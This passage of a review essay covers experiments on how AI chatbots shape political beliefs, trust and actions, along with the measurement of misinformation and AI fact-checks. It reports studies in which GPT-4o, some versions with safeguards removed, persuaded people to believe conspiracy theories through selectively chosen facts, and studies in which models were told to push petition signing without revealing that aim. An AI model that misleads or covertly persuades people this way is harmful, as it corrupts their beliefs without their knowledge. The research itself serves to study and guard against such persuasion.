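All these researchers paid their participants. Zhu and colleagues offered about $24 an hour, and still removed 27 per cent of the completed first sessions for poor quality. Payment brings in people who would otherwise avoid these conversations, so researchers can study how the conversations affect them. But paid studies show little about who would choose to have such a conversation unpaid, and the most hostile partisans may be the least likely to.

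Most of the experiments also tested a single conversation of a few minutes. Several of the researchers suggest that repeated conversations might have lasting effects, but there is little evidence for this yet. Zhu and colleagues brought 350 people back two weeks later for a second session. By then, the gap between participants' ratings of the two sides had widened again. The second session was about a different issue, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the original change had faded and how much had never applied to the new topic.

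The assigned persona is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the results to everyday AI use. Ordinary chatbots don't introduce themselves as Republicans, and people who ask one about tax policy aren't obviously talking to an opponent. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment also rated the more surprising personas, the opponent who agreed with them and the ally who disagreed, as poor representatives of their parties. Kim and colleagues present their chatbot as a tool for isolating one feature of political conversation, and their results are most convincing as evidence about that feature. To learn how ordinary chatbots affect partisan feelings, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use one, or not, for weeks.

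## Chatbot conversations and the accuracy of beliefs

Chatbots can change people's factual beliefs as well as their feelings. Researchers can ask whether people moved towards the chatbot's position (persuasion), whether their beliefs ended up closer to the truth (belief accuracy), and whether the chatbot's statements were true (claim accuracy). Many studies measure only one or two of these, and readers tend to make assumptions about the others.

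Suppose three chatbots each argue that the government should hire more police. Suppose also that burglary rose by 10 per cent last year, and that everyone starts by guessing that it rose by 4 per cent.

| What the chatbot does | Support for hiring police (0–100) | Guess at the rise in burglary | Error in the guess | Chatbot's claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the national figure | 50 → 58 | 4% → 9% | 6 → 1 | 95% |
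| Invents a higher figure | 50 → 58 | 4% → 25% | 6 → 15 | 60% |
| Gives only the true figure for the worst-hit city | 50 → 58 | 4% → 20% | 6 → 10 | 95% |

A researcher who asked only about police numbers would score all three chatbots the same, even though one left people better informed and two left them worse informed. A fact-checker reading the transcripts would catch the invented figure but would find no error where a chatbot quoted the figure for the worst-hit city.

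### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

Most later work copies the experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a short statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which either argued against the theory or discussed a neutral topic.

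Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in the other. In the experiment with a follow-up, it hadn't recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The evidence therefore covers persuasion, the accuracy of the chatbot's claims and, if the theories were false, the accuracy of participants' beliefs. A few conspiracies are real, and talking someone out of believing in one would make their beliefs less accurate.

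The published figures have since needed correcting. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The corrected archive that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 has 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still shows a fall in belief of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

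*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 people to find out why it works. The larger of its two studies varied one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original design | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
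| Participants know the chatbot wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. But each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may matter a little.

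The bottom two rows show tests of the measure. In the original design, the statement people rated often included their own evidence. Someone could lower their rating because the chatbot had disproved one detail, while still believing the theory just as firmly. Leaving that evidence out of the statement didn't shrink the effect, so this probably doesn't explain it. Demand effects are also a less likely explanation, because knowing the chatbot's purpose didn't make people more compliant.

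The other study compared the original design with an unrelated conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the treated group and 1.4 in the control group. A single tailored message, with no conversation, lowered it by 11.8 points. But most people in the treated group became less sure of their theory without rejecting it. The group's average rating was still 65.9, on the "true" side of the scale, and 23.1 per cent of those who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group.

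### Events too recent to have settled facts

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot conversations days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 participants). Among people who discussed their own conspiracy theory with the chatbot, belief in it fell by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, relative to people who discussed something unrelated. Relative to people given a plain list of the known facts, it fell by 5.6 and 6.5 points.

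Accuracy is harder to judge here. Some theories, such as the idea that someone had staged the Trump shooting, were already implausible. But the researchers also asked whether there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the event, and a few days afterwards nobody knew the right rating. With so little evidence in the Trump case, the chatbot relied less on facts and more on urging caution about the unknowns. That might make people better at handling uncertainty, but that is different from correcting a mistake.

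Support for political violence didn't change in the Kirk experiment. The group averages were only 10 to 12 out of 100, so this could be another floor effect. Later effects on other beliefs were mixed. Two months later, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot about the Trump shooting had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt on his life. The equivalent follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church, though general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

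In one case a change in belief did come with warmer feelings. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that chatbot conversations with 1,224 people lowered belief in these theories, and that participants who were initially unfavourable towards Jews became warmer towards them.

### Election denial

The belief most obviously connected to democracy is that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud. One chatbot fact-checked each participant's own claim and tailored its arguments to the participant's information. Another tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or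 a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The two chatbots' effects didn't differ significantly.

People who had denied the result most strongly changed their minds the most. That is encouraging, but extreme answers tend to become milder even without an intervention, so the fair comparison is with equally strong deniers in the control group.

In the original 2024 data, the chatbot lowered belief in 2020 election fraud by 10.6 points (interval 5.5 to 15.7). This is good evidence that a chatbot can correct a politically charged belief. But a Republican who now doubts that the 2020 election was stolen might still want the party to refuse to accept its next defeat.

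### The same chatbot arguing the other way

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion, as it should if facts are what persuade people. Each of the 2,724 American participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Another AI model scored the accuracy of every factual claim from 0 to 100.

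| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | Claim accuracy, arguing for | Claim accuracy, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

The chatbots in the top row scored about equally well on persuasion whether they argued for or against the theories. Again assuming that the theories were false, arguing against them made people's beliefs more accurate, while arguing for them made beliefs less accurate. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference.

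Telling the model to use only true claims helped a great deal. About 15 per cent of the time, it failed to argue for the conspiracy, often because it began by defending the theory but abandoned that position as the accurate facts accumulated. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, which implies that belief still rose by about 8 points in the rest. The model raised belief with claims almost as accurate as the debunker's by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, like the chatbot that quoted only the worst-hit city.

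In all three experiments, the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief, by 8 to 13 points. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because the researchers randomly assigned which side the chatbot argued but not what it said. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation* (2026) illustrates this problem by comparing a therapist and an internet troll, who would have very different conversations with the same rude chatbot.

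Participants couldn't easily tell that they were being misled. They rated the conspiracy-promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunker's and saw the two as about equally unbiased. The conspiracy-promoting chatbot also had a larger effect on their trust in AI. A second conversation correcting the false claims lowered belief by 17.7 points, and people who had used the first version of the chatbot ended up 5.8 points more sceptical than at the start. The damage was therefore reversible, at least when the correction came immediately and people knew it was a correction.

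### Persuasion on issues with no right answer

Researchers can't score policy opinions for accuracy, but they can check a chatbot's claims. In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after talking to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

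On average the claims scored 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and 81 per cent counted as accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. But when told to provide facts and evidence, a newer version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. For the larger GPT-4.5, the share fell under the same instruction from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

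The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. Such a chatbot would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or about 6.6, would be false. The average set-up made 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about 0.9, were false.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so their data don't support the idea that lying makes a model more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of packing in more claims. One training method also raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points without changing persuasiveness, so there isn't always a trade-off between the two.

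The amount of text also matters when comparing AI with people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and the models' averaged 294. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

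Both papers measured agreement with policies, so neither shows whether participants ended up better informed. A short test on the facts discussed would have shown this.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, in which a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preference more than video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that people who initially opposed the candidate moved most, and that conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality.

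The models relied on facts and evidence, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful (Nature Asia, 2025). Two chatbots could therefore persuade the same number of voters, but one could leave its voters with more false beliefs.

### Whether people learn anything

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured belief accuracy directly in randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Participants rated true and false statements about four political issues, researched two of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again.

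People came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, mainly on the issues they had researched. The gains were almost the same for chatbots and search. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the team work, reports that this held even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the finding that persuasive instructions make chatbots less accurate. Perhaps people researching a topic ask specific questions, which gives the chatbot less opportunity to argue. The test could also have missed some errors, since it only covers the statements its designers chose.

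In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey studied two nationally representative American samples, one researching crime rates and the other vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

These studies are closer to ordinary use than the persuasion experiments. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked at real political conversations with AI and found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 per cent of users' messages. Few people seem to go to a chatbot for a political argument. But a person who asks for information can get a slanted or incorrect answer, and a study has to examine the answers to find out how often that happens.

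### What audits of chatbot answers add and omit

In an audit, researchers ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and score the answers. They don't need participants, so they can test hundreds of questions, compare models and repeat the audit after every update. Audits are good at finding errors, such as invented electoral races or misidentified candidates. Most audits send questions through a developer interface, which lacks some features of the product people use, such as ChatGPT's ability to tailor answers using its memory of a user's past conversations.

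The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election* (2026), from Princeton University, audited the accounts of 160 real users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, a browser extension used each person's account to ask about the candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about which answers had used memory.

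Asking twice under each setting was sensible because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. With only one answer per setting, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of memory from this variation. In the preliminary results, answers with memory on leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial differences in sources or tone.

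An answer's slant doesn't show whether it is accurate, since a slanted answer may contain nothing false and a balanced one can get a candidate's record wrong. The audit also didn't measure effects on users. A slight lean in their own direction may reinforce what they already think, or they may not notice it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to keep the chatbot's memory on or off for several weeks before an election, then test what they know and ask how they plan to vote.

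Researchers can infer little about the electorate from even a well-measured effect on users unless they know how many people use chatbots this way. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information, ranging from 8 per cent in a Pew survey to 40 per cent in one from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Estimates depend on how the question is asked and which group is counted. Luettgau and colleagues found that in the week before the UK's 2024 election, 32 per cent of chatbot users had sought political information relevant to their vote from AI, but only 13 per cent of all eligible voters had. If using a chatbot made people's beliefs 1 point less accurate on a 100-point scale, the average loss of accuracy across all American adults would be 0.08 points on the low estimate and 0.4 points on the high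 one.

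## Telling true from false, and trusting the right sources

Most of the chatbot conversations described so far targeted one belief at a time. Fact-checks, content labels and media literacy lessons can affect how people judge hundreds of claims, most of them true, so researchers have to check that these treatments don't also lower belief in true claims.

### Why researchers need to ask about true claims

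Suppose people believe 60 per cent of true headlines and 40 per cent of false ones. After a lesson on fake news, they believe 50 per cent of the true headlines and 25 per cent of the false ones. Belief in false headlines has fallen by 15 points, but discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines, has risen only from 20 points (60 − 40) to 25 (50 − 25), because belief in true headlines fell too, by 10 points.

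Whether this lesson helps depends on how many of the headlines people read are false. In a feed of 50 true and 50 false headlines, it lowers the number they misjudge from 40 to 37.5. In a feed of 95 true and 5 false headlines, it raises that number from 40 to almost 49.

The second feed is more realistic, since outright false content is rare on social media, as Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. They add that rejecting a true claim often means holding a false belief. For example, someone who dismisses accurate reports that a vaccine works may well believe it doesn't. They also reanalysed seven studies and found treatments that significantly lowered ratings of false content but left discernment unchanged, because ratings of true content fell just as much.

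Guay and colleagues recommend using discernment as the main outcome, then reporting the effects on true and false items separately. Separate reporting matters because a treatment that makes people more trusting and one that makes them more suspicious can produce the same change in discernment. Researchers who think believing true news matters more than rejecting false news can give true items more weight, but should say so in their preregistration.

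### Separating ability from suspicion

Someone can fall for a false headline because they can't tell it from a true one, or because they believe nearly everything. Signal detection theory provides a separate score for each problem. Both scores are calculated from the hit rate, H, which is the share of true claims that a person judges true, and the false alarm rate, F, which is the share of false claims that they judge true.

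d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person separates true claims from false ones, and a score of 0 means they are guessing. Response bias, c, is positive if a person leans towards calling claims false and negative if they lean towards calling them true. Here are the scores for the lesson on fake news.

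| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.253 | −0.253 | 0.51 | 0 |
| After the lesson | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.674 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The lesson made people somewhat better at telling true from false and also more suspicious in general.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* adds a third cause, myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own side. In the meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, which covered 194,438 people in 40 countries, participants were about as good at telling true from false whether or not the news suited their politics, but they were much more sceptical of news that didn't (by 0.78 SD). Averaging results across both kinds of news would hide that difference.

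In the same meta-analysis, people on average rated true news 1.12 SD more accurate than false news, but they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news. Treatments that increase suspicion are therefore a worry, because most people already err toward too much doubt and these treatments push them further that way.

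### The dispute over which score to use

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object to subtracting average belief in false headlines from average belief in true ones, because the result changes when people become more cautious without getting any better at telling the headlines apart. Suppose that belief in true headlines falls from 90 to 65 per cent and belief in false ones from 70 to 35 per cent. The difference rises from 20 to 30 points, but d′ barely changes, from 0.76 to 0.77.

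Rating scales cause a similar problem. Higham and colleagues modelled people who were equally good at telling true from false but used a seven-point scale differently. The difference score was 1.00 for those who spread their answers across the scale and 2.18 for those who mostly answered 1 or 7.

They recommend using the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Across the three patterns of answers they modelled, the AUC varied by only 0.019.

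One experiment tested Bad News, an online game meant to make players resistant to fake news. The original researchers reported better discernment, because ratings of fake posts fell more than ratings of true ones. A reanalysis found almost no change in AUC (0.82 before the game and 0.83 after), but players had become significantly more inclined to call posts fake.

The two camps disagree partly because they care about different things. If a game makes people stop believing some false claims, it has changed their beliefs, even if it hasn't taught them a skill. That supports using the simple difference, provided that people haven't just changed how they use the scale. The AUC or d′ is the fairer test of a game that claims to teach people to spot fake news. Researchers can calculate all these scores from the same answers, so there is little reason to publish only one.

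No score can make up for a poor set of items. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true and two false news items, so each person's score on the false items could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The Bad News experiment used seven fake posts and two true ones, so its evidence about belief in true news came from only two posts. An even split of true and false items gives more precise results, which researchers can then reweight to match the mix in a real feed, as in the example of 95 true headlines and 5 false ones.

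### Believing a headline and sharing it

How well people distinguish true from false in what they believe can differ widely from how well they do so in what they share. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) asked Americans about 16 headlines. When the headlines had no labels, people rated the true ones 1.32 points more accurate than the false ones on a six-point scale, yet were slightly more willing to share the false ones. People share things because they are funny, alarming or useful to their side, so a treatment that improves what they believe may not improve what they share.

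Asking about accuracy first can make people more careful about sharing, so researchers often ask separate groups about accuracy and sharing. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* used this design. It also cites evidence that the headlines people say they would share in surveys get more shares on Twitter. This supports using survey answers to predict which headlines spread, but it doesn't show that a treatment that changes those answers will change actual sharing by the same amount.

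### AI fact-checks

The first large experiment on AI fact-checks shows why it is worth measuring both kinds of belief. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people also saw fact-checks from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, either automatically or when they clicked a button. Others saw fact-checks written by people. Some participants said whether they believed the headlines, and others said whether they would share them. The table shows changes in discernment, in percentage points, compared with people who saw no fact-checks.

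| Fact-checks | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | +18.1 | +9.0 |
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, on request | −0.3 | −0.7 |

None of the ChatGPT effects was significant. The interval for the −4.5 estimate ran from about −10 to 1, so a large benefit is very unlikely.

ChatGPT correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, so a test on false headlines alone would have made it look excellent. But it called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true, called 4 false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts its overall accuracy at 52 per cent if "unsure" counts as wrong. Its mistakes misled people, lowering belief in the true headlines it called false by 12.8 points and raising belief in the false headlines it was unsure about by 9.1 points.

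Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from a 15.6-point rise in belief in true headlines. Belief in false headlines hardly changed, so a study that measured only that would have made the opposite error and found human fact-checking almost useless.

AI models have improved a great deal since then. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. One chatbot used left-leaning sources and took a left-leaning perspective, and the other used right-leaning sources and took a right-leaning perspective. The chatbots judged 80 to 91 per cent of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the study. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after asking a chatbot about it. The table shows the average changes in trust in the first of the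 two studies.

| | Chatbot's verdict was right | Chatbot's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in true headlines | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| Trust in false headlines | −0.78 | +0.45 |

Correct verdicts widened the gap between trust in true and false headlines by about 1.7 points, and incorrect ones narrowed it by about 1.4. On those figures, a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time would widen the gap by 1.4 points on average, and one that was right less than about 45 per cent of the time would narrow it. This rough calculation ignores cases where the chatbot couldn't reach a verdict.

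No group rated the headlines twice without a fact-check, so some of the change may come from participants going along with whatever the chatbot told them. That could also explain why they followed wrong verdicts so readily.

The chatbot's politics mattered little. In the first study, though, people's trust in true headlines that favoured the other side rose less when they saw the chatbot as politically distant from them. There was no such pattern for false headlines, so a study that used only false headlines would have missed this effect.

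Good fact-checks don't necessarily make people better at judging headlines on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI lowered belief in misinformation but built no lasting discernment skills. To test whether people have gained that skill, researchers need to have them judge new headlines later, without the chatbot.

### Labels on AI-generated content

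A label such as "AI-generated" describes the origin of a piece of content, which can be true or false whether a person or an AI made it. Researchers therefore need to test labels on both true and false content from each source.

Altay and Gilardi tested labels on both true and false headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first experiment, labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of its accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 2.7 percentage points on average. The effect was similar whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labelling false headlines as false lowered these measures by 9.3 points. If the study had used only false headlines, the AI label would have looked like a weaker version of the "false" label, and the results would not have shown that it did little to help people tell true from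 false.

The second experiment tested why people reacted this way. The label had no significant effect when the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It lowered ratings when they said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and it lowered them by about as much when they explained nothing. People seem to assume that an unexplained label means AI did all of this.

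The result for images was more worrying. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU, with six posts for each combination of claim (true or false) and image (AI-generated or human-made). The table compares people who saw labels on some posts with people who saw no labels.

| Post | Effect of labels on people's judgement |
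|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More often correct |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Less often correct |
| False claim, human-made image | Less often correct |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

People apparently took a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. Sensitivity fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41, while response bias didn't change significantly. The fall was only just significant (p = 0.046), which suggests that labels didn't help overall and may have done a little harm. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be specific to images.

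Some other experiments on labels can't settle the question because of what they showed people. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of labelling AI-generated media, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that all the images were misleading, so any drop in belief counted as an improvement. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) had a high-quality sample of British adults, but each person read an article either with or without a label, so the study can show whether labels lower belief but not whether they improve judgement.

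### Deepfakes

In studies of deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings, people usually judge whether each item is real. In a test reported in *DF26* (2026), people judged 30 muted five-second videos, half of them fake. They correctly identified 76.0 per cent of the real videos but only 52.6 per cent of the newest fakes, barely better than guessing. On one older collection of videos in the same test, they correctly identified 75.5 per cent of the real videos and 74.5 per cent of the fakes.

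If we convert these figures into signal detection scores, d′ falls from about 1.35 for the older collection to 0.77 for the newer one, as expected. The response bias score, c, also falls, from about −0.02 to −0.32, because the newer fakes look more real, not because people became more gullible. The same people judged both collections in the same sitting and were just as good at recognising real videos. Researchers who compare response bias across years should therefore reuse some of the same items, or they may mistake better fakes for more trusting viewers.

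Warnings about deepfakes can also lower belief in real footage. Altay and Gilardi cite research in which telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that any video was fake. A warning campaign tested only on fake videos would look effective because of this general increase in doubt.

### Trust in reliable and unreliable sources

Measuring trust has the same problem as measuring belief, because the usual question, about trust in most news, covers reliable and unreliable outlets together. The invented figures below, on a scale from 0 to 100, show what happens when researchers measure only average trust.

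| | Trust in reliable outlets | Trust in unreliable outlets | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any treatment | 50 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Lesson on checking an outlet's record | 60 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Campaign praising journalism in general | 55 | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Advertising by unreliable outlets | 50 | 40 | 45 | 10 |

All three treatments raise average trust by five points, but only the lesson helps people trust the right outlets. Researchers can classify the outlets using fact-checkers' ratings. Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that the public's trust in individual outlets already correlates closely with those ratings in the US and Europe.

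Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels didn't change trust in news, journalists or news on social media. They didn't ask about trust in specific outlets, so the labels could still have shifted trust from one outlet to another.

Institutions are harder to classify, but researchers can check the records of some. A study could compare trust in an election office whose count survived an audit with trust in an organisation that spread false claims about that count. Social trust rose among people whose feeds Stray and colleagues altered, but it has no obvious benchmark, because nobody can check whether most people are trustworthy.

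### Trust in AI

Trust in a chatbot should likewise depend on whether it is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The strongest warning added facts about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

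Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among those who saw the strongest warning. The share who gave up the belief altogether was 34 per cent without a warning and 22 per cent with the strongest one. The warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell slightly, by 0.10 SD.

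The warning lowered trust in the chatbot and made it 28 per cent less persuasive. If economists are right about these topics, this left people less accurate, because the chatbot always argued for the economists' view. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the warning made people better at deciding when to trust AI. If the warning also made a misleading chatbot 28 per cent less persuasive, it would protect people as much as it harmed them here. To find out, researchers could randomly vary both the warning and the chatbot's accuracy, then check whether people trust the accurate chatbot more.

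People may also trust a chatbot because it shares their politics. When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 89 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, so some conservatives chose less accurate fact-checks. A general question about trust in AI wouldn't capture this partisan preference.

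*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even when disclosure was compulsory. If people who hide their AI use keep that trust, a measure of trust alone would give them higher scores than people who are honest about it.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Politicians can exploit general suspicion by claiming that a true story is false. Researchers call the benefit the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested for it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Williamson's summary, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, reports that politicians facing a scandal kept more support by falsely calling the story fake than by apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked with voters of different parties, but less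 well when there was video of the wrongdoing.

When a politician dismisses a true story as fake, people may stop believing it. A study that measures only belief in false claims can't detect this harm. Researchers also need to measure support for the politician separately from belief in the story, because Schiff and colleagues propose that the tactic might work either by making people unsure what happened or by rallying loyal supporters against the accusers. If support recovers and belief in the story falls, uncertainty is the more likely explanation. If support recovers among people who still believe the story, rallying is more likely.

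*CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video, cites a real case that the Associated Press reported in September 2025. President Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his team had indicated that it was real.

The tactic doesn't always work. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed online reactions in Sudan after a public figure called damaging footage AI-generated. Most commenters rejected the claim, arguing that AI could not yet produce the footage's insider jokes and local jargon, and many pointed to the man's bad reputation. People who choose to comment online may not represent the wider public. The argument about what AI can't do will get weaker as the technology improves, but a speaker's record will remain a useful clue.

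## Experiments that record what people do

A few experiments record actions, such as signing a real petition or giving money away, instead of survey answers. Most such evidence on AI comes from two papers by overlapping teams, with many members at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute.

### Signing petitions after talking to AI

In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants rated their support for a petition, talked to an AI model for about seven minutes, and then had the chance to sign. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim. The table shows the effects relative to a control group that had a neutral conversation.

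| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the organisation behind the petition | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus given to that organisation | +4.9 points | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull fundraising task (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

All four measures record behaviour, but some demand much more of participants than others. Deciding which charity receives the researchers' money costs the participant nothing, so it is barely more demanding than answering a survey question. Donating part of a bonus does cost the participant money, and the average donation rose by only 8 pence. The effect on clicking was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. Signing rose the most, perhaps partly because the models' messages urged participants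 to sign.

The control group heard no arguments for the petition, so the experiments can't show how much more effective a conversation is than a good leaflet. The researchers didn't store names and email addresses, which protects participants' privacy but makes it hard to check how many people gave real details.

### Whether changing minds predicts action

The models changed opinions too. In March 2026, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 SD, so measuring only opinions would have shown that the conversations had an effect. It is less clear whether opinions can show which kind of conversation will get people to act.

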